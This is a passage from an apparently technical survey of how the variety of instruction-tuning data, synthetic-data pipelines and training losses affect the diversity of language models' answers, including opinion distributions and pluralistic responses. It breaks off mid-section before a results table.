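The process produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 54% came with a suitable input and a correct answer. Even so, training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8.

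The 0.7 rule compares wording, so it can reduce the variety of opinions in the data. It would reject "Argue that hard work is bad" as a near-duplicate of "Argue that hard work is good", because the two share five of their six words in order and score 0.83. It would keep both "Is it good to be a hard worker?" and "Should people work hard?", which are close in meaning but score only 0.17. (These examples are invented.) *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses embeddings to filter out near-duplicates, skipping any candidate whose cosine similarity to an already chosen example reaches a set limit. This should catch more paraphrases, but opposed requests about the same subject may also have similar embeddings.

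A filter can only remove repetition that the model has already produced. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, instead varied the prompt by adding a different persona to each request. Fröhling and colleagues took the personas for their toxicity labels from this collection, called Persona Hub. According to The Decoder, some of its personas come from web texts and others from relationships to existing personas. The public release, Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), initially contained 200,000 of the billion personas and 50,000 instructions.

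*Designing Nemotron Personas* describes how NVIDIA uses personas to start off chats, tool-use examples and safety refusals in the training data for its Nemotron models. However, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan found that persona-driven instructions were significantly less diverse in wording than those written by people.

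Instruction datasets have grown much larger since Self-Instruct. *FineInstructions* (2026) reports about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates, with no template accounting for more than 0.09% of them. But variety grew much more slowly than size. Doubling the number of source documents increased the number of templates in use by only about 18% (a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.24).

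Comparisons between datasets rarely show what variety contributes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, had a model read a web document, imagine a user with a reason to ask for help, and write that user's request. Their million instructions had the highest Vendi Score of the synthetic sets they compared. A Llama model trained on them won 19.2% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, compared with 7.1% for one trained on ten million instructions from another set. But the researchers had also selected for difficult, specific requests, which may explain much of the gain. Isolating the effect of variety requires datasets of equal size and similar quality.

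### Distances between instructions

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each. They selected the examples in several ways and made some datasets deliberately repetitive. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 grade the models on two chat benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval.

Existing diversity measures predicted the grades only moderately well, so the researchers designed their own, NovelSum. It adds up the novelty of every example in a dataset. The novelty of example *i* is

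*v*ᵢ = Σ (1/*r*ᵢⱼ)^α · σⱼ^β · *d*ᵢⱼ, summed over all other examples *j*.

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between the embeddings of examples *i* and *j*, and *r*ᵢⱼ is *j*'s rank among *i*'s neighbours, where the nearest has rank 1. The density σⱼ is one divided by the total distance from *j* to its ten nearest neighbours in the full pool of candidates. In the main experiments, α is 1 and β is 0.5.

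The ranks give near neighbours more weight. Suppose an example has three neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, all with a density of 1. The plain sum of the distances is 1.5, and the weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.65. If the nearest neighbour becomes an exact duplicate, the plain sum falls by 7% and the weighted sum by 15%, so NovelSum penalises the repetition more. The density term enlarges distances in crowded regions such as maths and code, where a model can still learn different things from texts with similar embeddings.

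The table shows how well several measures predicted the grades. Each figure averages the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings:

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Total cosine distance between pairs | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi Score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
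| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

For Llama, NovelSum's Pearson correlation was 0.98 and its Spearman correlation 0.95. These are very high, but extreme cases probably contribute to them. Some of the repetitive datasets had only 100 unique examples, so they would be easy to reject without a formula. Other datasets came from different sources, such as conversations by internet users and examples by one company's employees, and may also differ in quality. The result also depends on the settings. Raising α to 2 lowered the average correlation for Llama from 0.97 to 0.81, and raising β to 1 lowered it to 0.76.

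Yang and colleagues also used the formula to choose data. Finding the subset with the highest NovelSum would take far too long, so their greedy method, NovelSelect, repeatedly adds the candidate that is most novel relative to the examples already chosen. Llama trained on 10,000 examples chosen this way scored 6.47 out of 10 on MT-bench and 78.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.18 and 75.5% for random selection. NovelSelect also beat four other diversity methods, one of which did worse than random selection. Careful selection from an already varied pool therefore improves the model modestly.

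### Variety in gradients

Two maths problems can have different settings but need the same reasoning, and text embeddings may reflect the setting more than the reasoning. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares examples by their gradients, the directions in which training on them would change a model's parameters. To a first approximation, training on one example helps with another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, so a set with varied gradients should help with a wider range of unseen problems.

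Their measure, G-Vendi, applies the Vendi Score to gradients instead of text embeddings. A small model with half a billion parameters computes the gradient for each example. The program scales each gradient to length 1 and compresses it to 1,024 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products. These dot products replace the cosine similarities between texts.

To test G-Vendi, Jung and colleagues drew 300 subsets from large pools of synthetic data, controlling for size and quality. They trained small models on these subsets and tested them on seven unfamiliar benchmarks in each of two areas, maths and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). G-Vendi had a Spearman correlation of about 0.90 with performance in maths and 0.89 in inference. The Vendi Score of text embeddings had correlations of 0.75 and 0.84.

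In a smaller test with five maths subsets of 10,000 examples each, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on unfamiliar benchmarks differed by up to 25.4% depending on the training subset. Some varied sets of 10,000 examples beat less varied sets of 100,000. On tests resembling the training data, however, the amount of data mattered more than its variety.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether personas add the right kind of variety. They generated one set of maths problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. These are the results for samples of 10,000 problems:

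| Source of variety | Performance on unfamiliar tests | G-Vendi | Vendi Score of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many example problems, few personas | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Few example problems, many personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

Embeddings favoured the set that trained the worse model. The personas had given the problems more varied topics and phrasing, but fewer kinds of reasoning. (The test doesn't show that personas are useless, because the second set also had a hundredth as many example problems to draw on.)

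Prismatic Synthesis, the method that gives the paper its name, groups the existing examples into clusters by gradient, asks a language model for new examples, and keeps only those that fall into sparsely filled clusters. It then repeats the process with the enlarged pool. For the final datasets, the number of clusters was 1% of the number of examples, and the smaller half of the clusters counted as sparsely filled.

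In maths, this method produced a million problems, with solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. A model trained on them averaged 75.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for a similar-sized model whose training solutions came from a generator about 20 times larger. Without the gradient step, adding more synthetic problems stopped helping between 50,000 and 100,000 problems. Personas helped when there were fewer than 5,000 problems, but their advantage disappeared as the dataset grew.

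*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) also reports a correlation between the diversity of synthetic maths data and the performance of models trained on it. The relationship can be much weaker outside such reasoning tasks. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes 112 ways of generating examples to train detectors of problems such as sycophancy and toxicity. Adding a diversity measure to the usual quality checks made their predictions of detector performance more consistent, but no correlation exceeded 0.49.

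### Choosing instructions by features or by answers

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, selected instructions using a sparse autoencoder instead of text embeddings or gradients. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their greedy method goes through the instructions from longest to shortest and keeps each one that activates a feature that none of the instructions already kept activates.

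One study tested models on instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword three times. A model trained on 3,000 examples, chosen by a greedy method from a set of 70,000, followed 34.8% of prompts, compared with 35.5% for the full set and 28.5% for a cosine filter. On another dataset, taking the 3,000 longest instructions worked slightly better than the greedy method. Longer texts also activate more features, so it is hard to separate the benefits of variety and length.

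Other methods measure how models respond to an instruction. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each instruction at a high temperature, then scores the instruction by how far apart the answers are and in how many directions they spread. Choosing 10,000 instructions with this score beat other selection methods on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding.

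In *CROWDSELECT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected instructions using answers from 19 models and scores from three reward models. They favoured instructions that most models answered badly, that produced widely varying scores, or on which larger models reliably did better than smaller ones. They also drew equally from ten clusters to keep the topics varied. One small Llama model trained on the selected instructions scored 7.10 on MT-bench, compared with 6.39 for the best earlier method.

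A question on which people disagree might well score highly on answer divergence. But answers can also vary widely because the models can't answer the question reliably, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. CrowdSelect uses disagreement among models to find useful questions, but its standard procedure then keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each instruction, so the disagreement is lost before training.

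Selection rules that work for human data may also fail on synthetic data. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) tested this on classification and grammar tasks instead of instruction tuning. Selecting the examples on which a model was most confident during training worked well for human data but generally poorly for synthetic data. The researchers also discarded so many near-duplicates that they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as they needed.

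### One cent against $1.30

Human-written data may be too expensive to compete with synthetic data, even if it is more varied. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts, using instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimization. Each example contained a request and two responses, one marked as better.

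A human example cost an estimated $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. A synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. For helpfulness, $400 bought 307 human examples or about 39,000 synthetic ones.

Nearly all the cost of the synthetic data came from judging. For helpfulness, generating the conversations with a small Llama model cost $15.56 in total, while using a larger Qwen model to compare each pair of responses 32 times cost $1,053. Varied text without preference labels could therefore cost far less than a cent per example, at least with a small generator.

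Banerjee and colleagues measured how often a judge model chose the trained model's response over a reference response (the win rate). Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within a budget of a few hundred dollars, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. For one model, Olmo 3 7B, the win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, and more of its responses stopped mid-sentence.

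Spending up to $1,000 on human data did little to improve helpfulness. At $13,000, which paid for 10,000 examples, the best human source beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human examples, then rose to 53% with 12,000, well below what synthetic data had achieved for a few hundred dollars.

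The human sources also differed greatly from one another. In the best one, HelpSteer3, annotators compared chatbot responses according to explicit guidelines. Another consisted of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and models trained on it performed worse than they had before the training. Votes may reward jokes and agreement with a community's norms as well as helpfulness.

Mixing human and synthetic data led to a lower average win rate than using the better of the two alone in nearly every case. The researchers spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data for these mixtures. On summaries, for example, Llama scored between 52% and 56% with mixtures, 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone.

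Most of these mixtures still contained more synthetic than human examples. For helpfulness, 95% of the budget bought 9,500 human examples, and the remaining 5% bought about 64,000 synthetic ones. With 99% spent on human examples, synthetic examples were still a slight majority for helpfulness, but not for summaries, where each synthetic example cost nearly twice as much. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Lambert's advice to mix in human data to avoid collapse. It also didn't test whether a few human examples, chosen to supply what the generator lacks, would help.

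One 8-billion-parameter model generated all the synthetic text. A stronger model might raise the plateau, and using several different models might delay it. The generator received a random persona from Persona Hub for each conversation but tended to reuse a few templates regardless of the persona. The researchers discarded documents with overused five-word phrases, which removed many of the helpfulness conversations. In the printed example of a discarded conversation, a Trump voter asks about the Trump administration's record, while the retained example is a general discussion of digital platforms. A rule about repeated phrases can therefore also remove a person with a definite political position, although one pair of examples is not enough to judge the filter as a whole.

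The judge was also a model, and two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. This makes the judge a reasonable substitute for an individual annotator, although 50 comparisons is a small sample.

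For questions of opinion, using win rate as the measure is a greater limitation. The judge reads one response to each request, so a model that defends hard work every time it is asked can win as often as one whose answers vary. The helpfulness judge is even told to give "the ranking that the majority of humans would give", so a well-argued minority view could lose for that reason alone. Win rate plateaus when more synthetic data stops improving individual responses, but viewpoints could disappear well before that point without affecting the score.

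### From requests to opinions

The most useful lesson for collecting opinions is that the data should vary in whatever the model needs to learn. In maths, adding kinds of reasoning helped more than adding personas. For contested questions, the closest equivalent to kinds of reasoning is probably the range of reasons behind the opinions, which Hayati and colleagues tried to count by clustering criteria. A developer could adapt NovelSelect or Prismatic Synthesis to look for under-represented reasons, but this would need to be tested separately.

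The existing scores would measure the range of opinion poorly. In a set of 10,000 examples about different norms, most of the distance between examples comes from their subjects, so changing a tenth of the answers from the majority view to a minority view might barely affect NovelSum.

More surprisingly, G-Vendi can also treat opposed opinions as repetition. Suppose a model can answer a question only with "yes" or "no". Training on "yes" pushes its parameters in exactly the opposite direction from training on "no", so the two scaled gradients have a dot product of −1. The similarity table for this pair has eigenvalues of 1 and 0, which gives a G-Vendi of 1, the same as for two identical "yes" examples. The gradients for full-sentence answers would not be such exact opposites.

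That makes some sense for problems with a correct answer, where a contradictory example is probably an error. The quality filter in Prismatic Synthesis relies on the same assumption. It keeps a maths problem only if at least two of three generated solutions agree, and an inference item only if two generated labels match. The benchmarks score inference against a single correct label, even though annotators often disagree about inference items. A filter like this would remove many of the questions that divide people if it were applied to opinions.

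More varied instructions can bring more contested subjects into the training data, but they don't by themselves add more views on each subject. If each question has only one answer in the data, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer every time. Adding questions answered from the same outlook would teach the model that outlook on more subjects.

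## Does training on varied answers make a model's answers more varied?

In theory, a model trained on several answers to the same question should learn to give them in the same proportions as the data. Suppose that 60% of the answers to "Is it good to be a hard worker?" in a training set are "yes" and 40% are "no". If a model answers "yes" with probability *p*, its average loss on this question is

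−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*).

A model that matches the data (*p* = 0.6) has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that answers "yes" 99% of the time has an average loss of 1.85, because its loss on each "no" in the data is 4.6. Training therefore strongly penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer found in the data.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove that a model with a low enough loss must have about the right amount of variety. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a question are the same. For the data it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for the model that nearly always answers "yes" it is 0.98. Dividing the model's figure by the data's gives a collision ratio of about 1.9, where 1 would mean that the model repeats itself exactly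 as often as the data does. If *L* is the model's loss and *L*₀ the lowest possible loss, the theorem is

|*C*(model) − *C*(data)| ≤ √(*L* − *L*₀).

A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time has a loss 0.023 above the minimum, so its collision probability can differ from the data's by at most 0.15. The actual difference is 0.06.

The theorem compares the model with the whole population of answers, but a training set is only a sample. A model that perfectly fits one answer per question has a collision probability of 1. A model that perfectly fits ten answers drawn at random from the 60/40 population has an expected collision probability of 0.57, close to the true 0.52.

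A collision ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model gives each answer as often as the data does. If 60% of the answers to a yes/no question in the data are "yes", a model that answers "yes" 40% of the time would have the same collision probability as the data.

### Training on human answers

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a question with its answer options. Before training, three of the four models were too repetitive on every survey, with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1.

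Smaller training sets could make the results worse. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started with about the right amount of variety. Training it on a small set of examples from the General Social Survey raised its ratio to 2.22, and training on more data brought the ratio back down.

The researchers also trained the models on human solutions to programming problems. Before training, two models gave more varied solutions than the programmers and two gave less varied ones. Training moved all four towards the human level, so ordinary instruction tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output. But the training answers were written by people, and the tests used the same kind of material as the training. Training on opinions written by a model would, in the same way, reproduce whatever mix of opinions that model wrote.

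### Several answers per question

In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) compare training on one answer per question to a lottery, because chance or a selection rule decides which of many valid answers the model sees. They study the effect of keeping *K* answers to each of a dataset's *N* questions.

The average loss on such a dataset is an estimate of the loss on all possible questions and answers. Its variance is

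*B*/*N* + *W*/(*NK*),

where *B* measures how much the loss differs between questions and *W* how much it differs between answers to the same question. More answers reduce only the second term, so the benefit levels off. If a new question costs *c* times as much as another answer, the best number of answers per question is √(*cW*/*B*).

To test this, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one or two randomly chosen answers per question from four datasets. They then measured the loss on answers that the model had not seen:

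| Dataset | *W*/*B* | Best *K* if *c* = 10 | Loss, one answer | Loss, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.10 | 3.3 | 0.792 | 0.712 |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.556 | 1.515 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.052 | 1.038 |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.893 |

Adding a second answer helped most where answers to the same question differed most, as the formula predicts. On the Gold dataset, the loss kept falling for all seven models tested as the number of answers per question rose to 16, while coverage of the unseen answers stopped improving between eight and 16.

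However, a set with two answers per question also has twice as many training pairs, and one of the paper's experiments suggests that quantity explains much of the gain. The researchers compared three ways of giving a model four pairs per item instead of one. Four different answers to one wording of the question lowered the loss from 1.691 to 1.622. Four wordings lowered it to 1.616 with different answers and to 1.630 with nearly identical answers. Training on nearly identical answers therefore achieved about four fifths of the largest reduction in loss.

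Choosing training answers at random gave the best fit to the unseen answers. Keeping only the answers that a reward model scored highest, as many pipelines do, gave the worst fit and the least diverse output, because it changed the proportions of different answers that the model was learning.

The answers must also differ in the way the developer cares about. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes training on several answers that say the same thing in different words, after removing any whose meaning has changed. That suits its purpose of detecting errors, but the same check would remove every opposing view if it were applied to opinions.

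### The stage at which variety disappears

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes chat models repetitive. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured two families of open models after each stage, using the 100 open-ended requests from the disputed Hivemind study. They sampled 50 answers per request and averaged the embedding similarities. The last stage in the table is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers:

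| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the requests with the most uniform answers at that stage remained the most uniform later. But the comparison leaves out the base models, which seldom answer a bare request, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from instruction tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of about 0.7 even between answers with different ideas. If the scores are comparable, preference tuning may have considerably reduced the variety of the Tulu models' answers.

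Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include a base model. They followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B through the same three stages, with 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The figures are changes in the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
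|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned from 2.3 million worked solutions from only two models. The Instruct version began as a copy of the tuned Think model and then learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of tuning restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Broader data therefore seems to make a model's output more varied, although the new examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the written reasoning.

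Instruct then lost most of its advantage during preference tuning, and both versions ended up about equally repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when variety disappears more than how much remains. A developer who tunes a model on varied answers should therefore measure variety again after preference tuning.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming benchmark, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Models trained without instruction or preference tuning kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

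Contested questions have no correct answers to filter by. On PRISM, a dataset about contested values, Think's answers were 78% less varied than the base model's, measured by embedding distance. But a classifier found more contradiction than agreement among them. Think's answers may have kept opposing views while their phrasing converged, or they may just have been inconsistent.

### One metaphor in a thousand examples

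Fortier and colleagues suspected that a model's answers are already alike before any tuning, and tested whether tuning data could change this. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a [image]". They then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five other topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For most of these topics, some images appeared much more often than others, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia, although none of the 30 metaphors used these images.

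Next they added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data and trained the model again. The result depended on how common the added image had been in the model's earlier output:

| Image in the added metaphor | Share of outputs that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's most common image | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1–12% |
| A food that it had never used | 0% |

For example, one copy of a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the sandwich began to appear in the model's metaphors only when the training data contained five to seven copies. Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies preferences from pretraining but hardly adds new ones, and that diversifying the tuning data might not directly fix the sameness of a model's answers.

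They found more support for the first part of this conclusion by prompting base models. When the prompt began like a chatbot's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help", base Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. Its metaphors were more varied when the opening was plainer.

The second part goes well beyond the evidence. The experiment covered five topics and one 8-billion-parameter model, and added one example per topic to a set of almost a thousand. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a broad change in the data. Someone trying to diversify a dataset would add many plausible but uncommon answers. The five to seven sandwiches suggest that even a strange answer needs little repetition.

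Results in their appendix also tentatively suggest that unusual examples can help without the model copying them. When the experiment updated all the model's parameters, the food images still never appeared, but the share of the favourite image fell for all five topics, from 57% to 39% for the river and from 79% to 32% for the photograph. In another test, base Llama's prompt included three example metaphors before it wrote about time. With well-known examples, 99% of its metaphors used a river or a thief. With less conventional ones, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 other images. These are single runs on a few topics, so they are only preliminary evidence.

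Changing the whole mix of training data has a clear effect on how varied a model's output is, though one example in a thousand may do nothing. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with each set split equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model's own stories were more varied in topic when the training stories covered more topics. The same happened when the researchers varied the number of personas in the stories.

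### Training on many kinds of variation

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built a training set for questions with many valid answers. It draws on more than 40 sources, including survey responses, ratings on subjective tasks, collections of similar texts and random numbers. Much of the data consists of several answers from each person.

Each training sequence has a description of the task followed by many examples in random order, and the loss is computed only on the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, it can use only the description, so its loss is lowest if its probabilities match the whole range of likely outputs. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, for instance to work out how a survey respondent tends to answer.

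The researchers trained three base models and tested them on seven datasets from other sources, most of them distributions of human responses. The trained models came closer to the true proportions than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, did about equally well in 10 and did worse in one. The developers' instruction-tuned versions were further from the true proportions than the base models in 20 of the 21.

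They also set 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, and counted the distinct valid answers among 100 attempts. These are averages over the three models, with no examples in the prompt for the second test. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

| Model | Distance from true proportions | Distinct valid answers |
|---|---|---|
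| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Base model tuned on 3,900 sequences with single right answers | 0.111 | 12.7 |
| Base model tuned on 3,900 Spectrum sequences | 0.086 | 21.8 |
| Base model tuned on 38,800 Spectrum sequences | 0.069 | 36.7 |

The two small training sets had the same format and size, so their results differed because of their content. Training on varied answers produced many more distinct answers and kept the proportions about as accurate as the base model's, while training on single right answers made the proportions less accurate. Only the larger set made them more accurate than the base model's. The long sequences mattered less, since training on only the first output in each sequence still gave a distance of 0.067 and 37.9 distinct answers.

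This is the best evidence that variety can carry over to new tasks, but the trained models are not finished assistants. Their general abilities were close to those of the base models and below those of the instruction-tuned versions. On one set of chat requests, they gave more distinct usable answers than either. On another, they did no better than the base model with a suitable prompt, and they often failed to follow requirements such as answering in five words.

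### Choosing the content before the wording

Springer and colleagues tried to keep the variety of the base model's answers while tuning it on an ordinary instruction dataset. They reasoned that instruction tuning should teach a model how to express an idea without changing which ideas it picks.

The method starts in pretraining. Another model labels each passage with short tags for features such as topic, setting and people, and the new model learns to write the tags before the text. In instruction tuning, each training example consists of a request, tags and an answer, but the loss excludes the tags. The model therefore learns to answer given a request and tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags, which might include Baghdad as the setting, and then writes a story that fits them.

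The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and used Tulu 3's general instruction data for tuning. They scored the variety of the models' stories by the entropy of labels such as genre, location and main character:

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with tags | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
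| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Answers to three sets of chat requests also became more varied, and accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed. However, the method needs a base model that has seen tags throughout pretraining. When the researchers used tags only for tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, achieving less than half of the full method's improvement. Most developers start from someone else's base model, so they couldn't use the full method. For opinions, the tags would presumably have to include a stance and a reason, and nobody has tested whether a model's choices of stance and reason would stay varied.

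### Changing the loss

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and change how training uses it. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, first confirmed that the standard loss reduces variety. They tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. Afterwards, answers to the same prompt shared more words and phrases in every case except Qwen3 8B on one of the two tests. They suggest that this happens because the model neglects rare patterns in the tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining.

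Their alternative, the TOFU loss, addresses each cause separately. To limit forgetting, it calculates the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, raising each one to the power 1/β and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and the model gives the correct token a probability of 90%. The sharpened probability is almost 99%, so training on this example changes the model little, and the model can keep some probability on other tokens.

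To make rare patterns count for more, the loss multiplies each token's contribution by a weight that depends on the model's original probability *p* for that token:

*g*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)^γ − γ*p*(1 − *p*)^(γ−1) ln *p*.

If γ is 2, a token with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 1.22, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.03.

The table shows the results for Mistral 12B, a base model. Overlap runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more varied answers, and a language model graded quality out of 5:

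| Training | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short prompts: overlap | Short prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Standard loss | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| TOFU loss | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

TOFU removed most of the added repetition and lowered quality only slightly. Measuring overlap in words could miss ideas repeated in different words, but TOFU also did better on NoveltyBench, which counts answers that differ in meaning. The gain therefore extended to several kinds of request that the researchers had not tuned for.

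The method is less suitable for soft labels, because its loss is no longer lowest when the model matches the data. Suppose 90% of annotators choose one label and 10% choose another. With β at 0.5, and leaving out the extra weight for rare tokens, the sharpened probabilities match the data when the model's own probabilities are 75% and 25%. Exaggerating a minority view might be harmless in a model used for brainstorming, but it would be a serious error in one used to estimate how opinion is split.

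### Does a match on one task carry over?

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a chat model with 1 billion parameters directly on the share of people who gave each answer to a question. One dataset consisted of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. On questions outside the training set, the average earth mover's distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the temperature without training, with one setting for all questions, lowered the distance only to 0.17.

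Jo also trained the model on one poll topic at a time and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination brought an improvement. Training on questions about politics or COVID-19 especially helped the model predict answers about trust in institutions, which makes sense because people's views on these subjects are related.

Open-ended answers were harder to match. The second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people answer prompts such as naming something people read besides books. Training reduced the average total variation distance on new questions by 7 points, to 0.67, so about two thirds of the model's probability would still have to move to match the human answers.

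Jo then sampled 100 replies to each of eight everyday prompts. The replies of the model trained on polls did not visibly change, even when it was asked for its thoughts on the death penalty or universal healthcare. Its training had only taught it which option letters to choose. The *Family Feud* model changed more, and mostly for the worse. It gave shorter replies, left about a third of its stories unfinished and often left out the punchline of a joke. Its jokes were more varied, but more of its stories were about a girl in a village.

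The model was very small, and Jo judged the replies informally. Still, a model can learn how people divide on a poll question without giving more varied answers when asked for its opinion in conversation. Developers who want varied written opinions should probably train on written opinions and test the model on questions outside the training set.

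## Can a model be trained to present several views on a contested question?

A developer can use a varied set of opinions to train two different behaviours. If a user asks whether organ donation should be mandatory, a model could set out the main positions in a single answer, which is called Overton pluralism. It could instead argue whichever side the user requests, which Wu and Bodhwani call steerable pluralism.

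A model that can defend any position on request may still offer only one when the user doesn't specify a side. Presenting many views is also different from sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

### Training on staged debates

In *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced DebaTune, an early method for teaching a model to argue a requested side. They had noticed that chat models often drift from the side they are supposed to take. When a user with religious concerns asked Vicuna, an open chat model, to argue against mandatory organ donation, it still argued that donation was good.

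Li and colleagues collected 710 contested topics and set 80 aside for testing. GPT-3.5 wrote short arguments for and against each topic, and two copies of the model then debated each argument without having to agree. The first copy wrote a statement defending the argument. The second looked for logical flaws and raised objections, and the first answered them and revised its statement. After two rounds, the first copy wrote a final version that drew on the whole debate.

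The final statements were used as the answers in the instruction-tuning data. Each request specified the topic, the side and the argument to defend. With three arguments per side, the 630 training topics gave 3,780 examples.

To test the tuned models, the researchers had GPT-4 read each answer without knowing which side it was meant to take, and estimate how much of it supported the topic. An answer passed if it stuck entirely to the requested side. These are the pass rates for models with 7 billion parameters:

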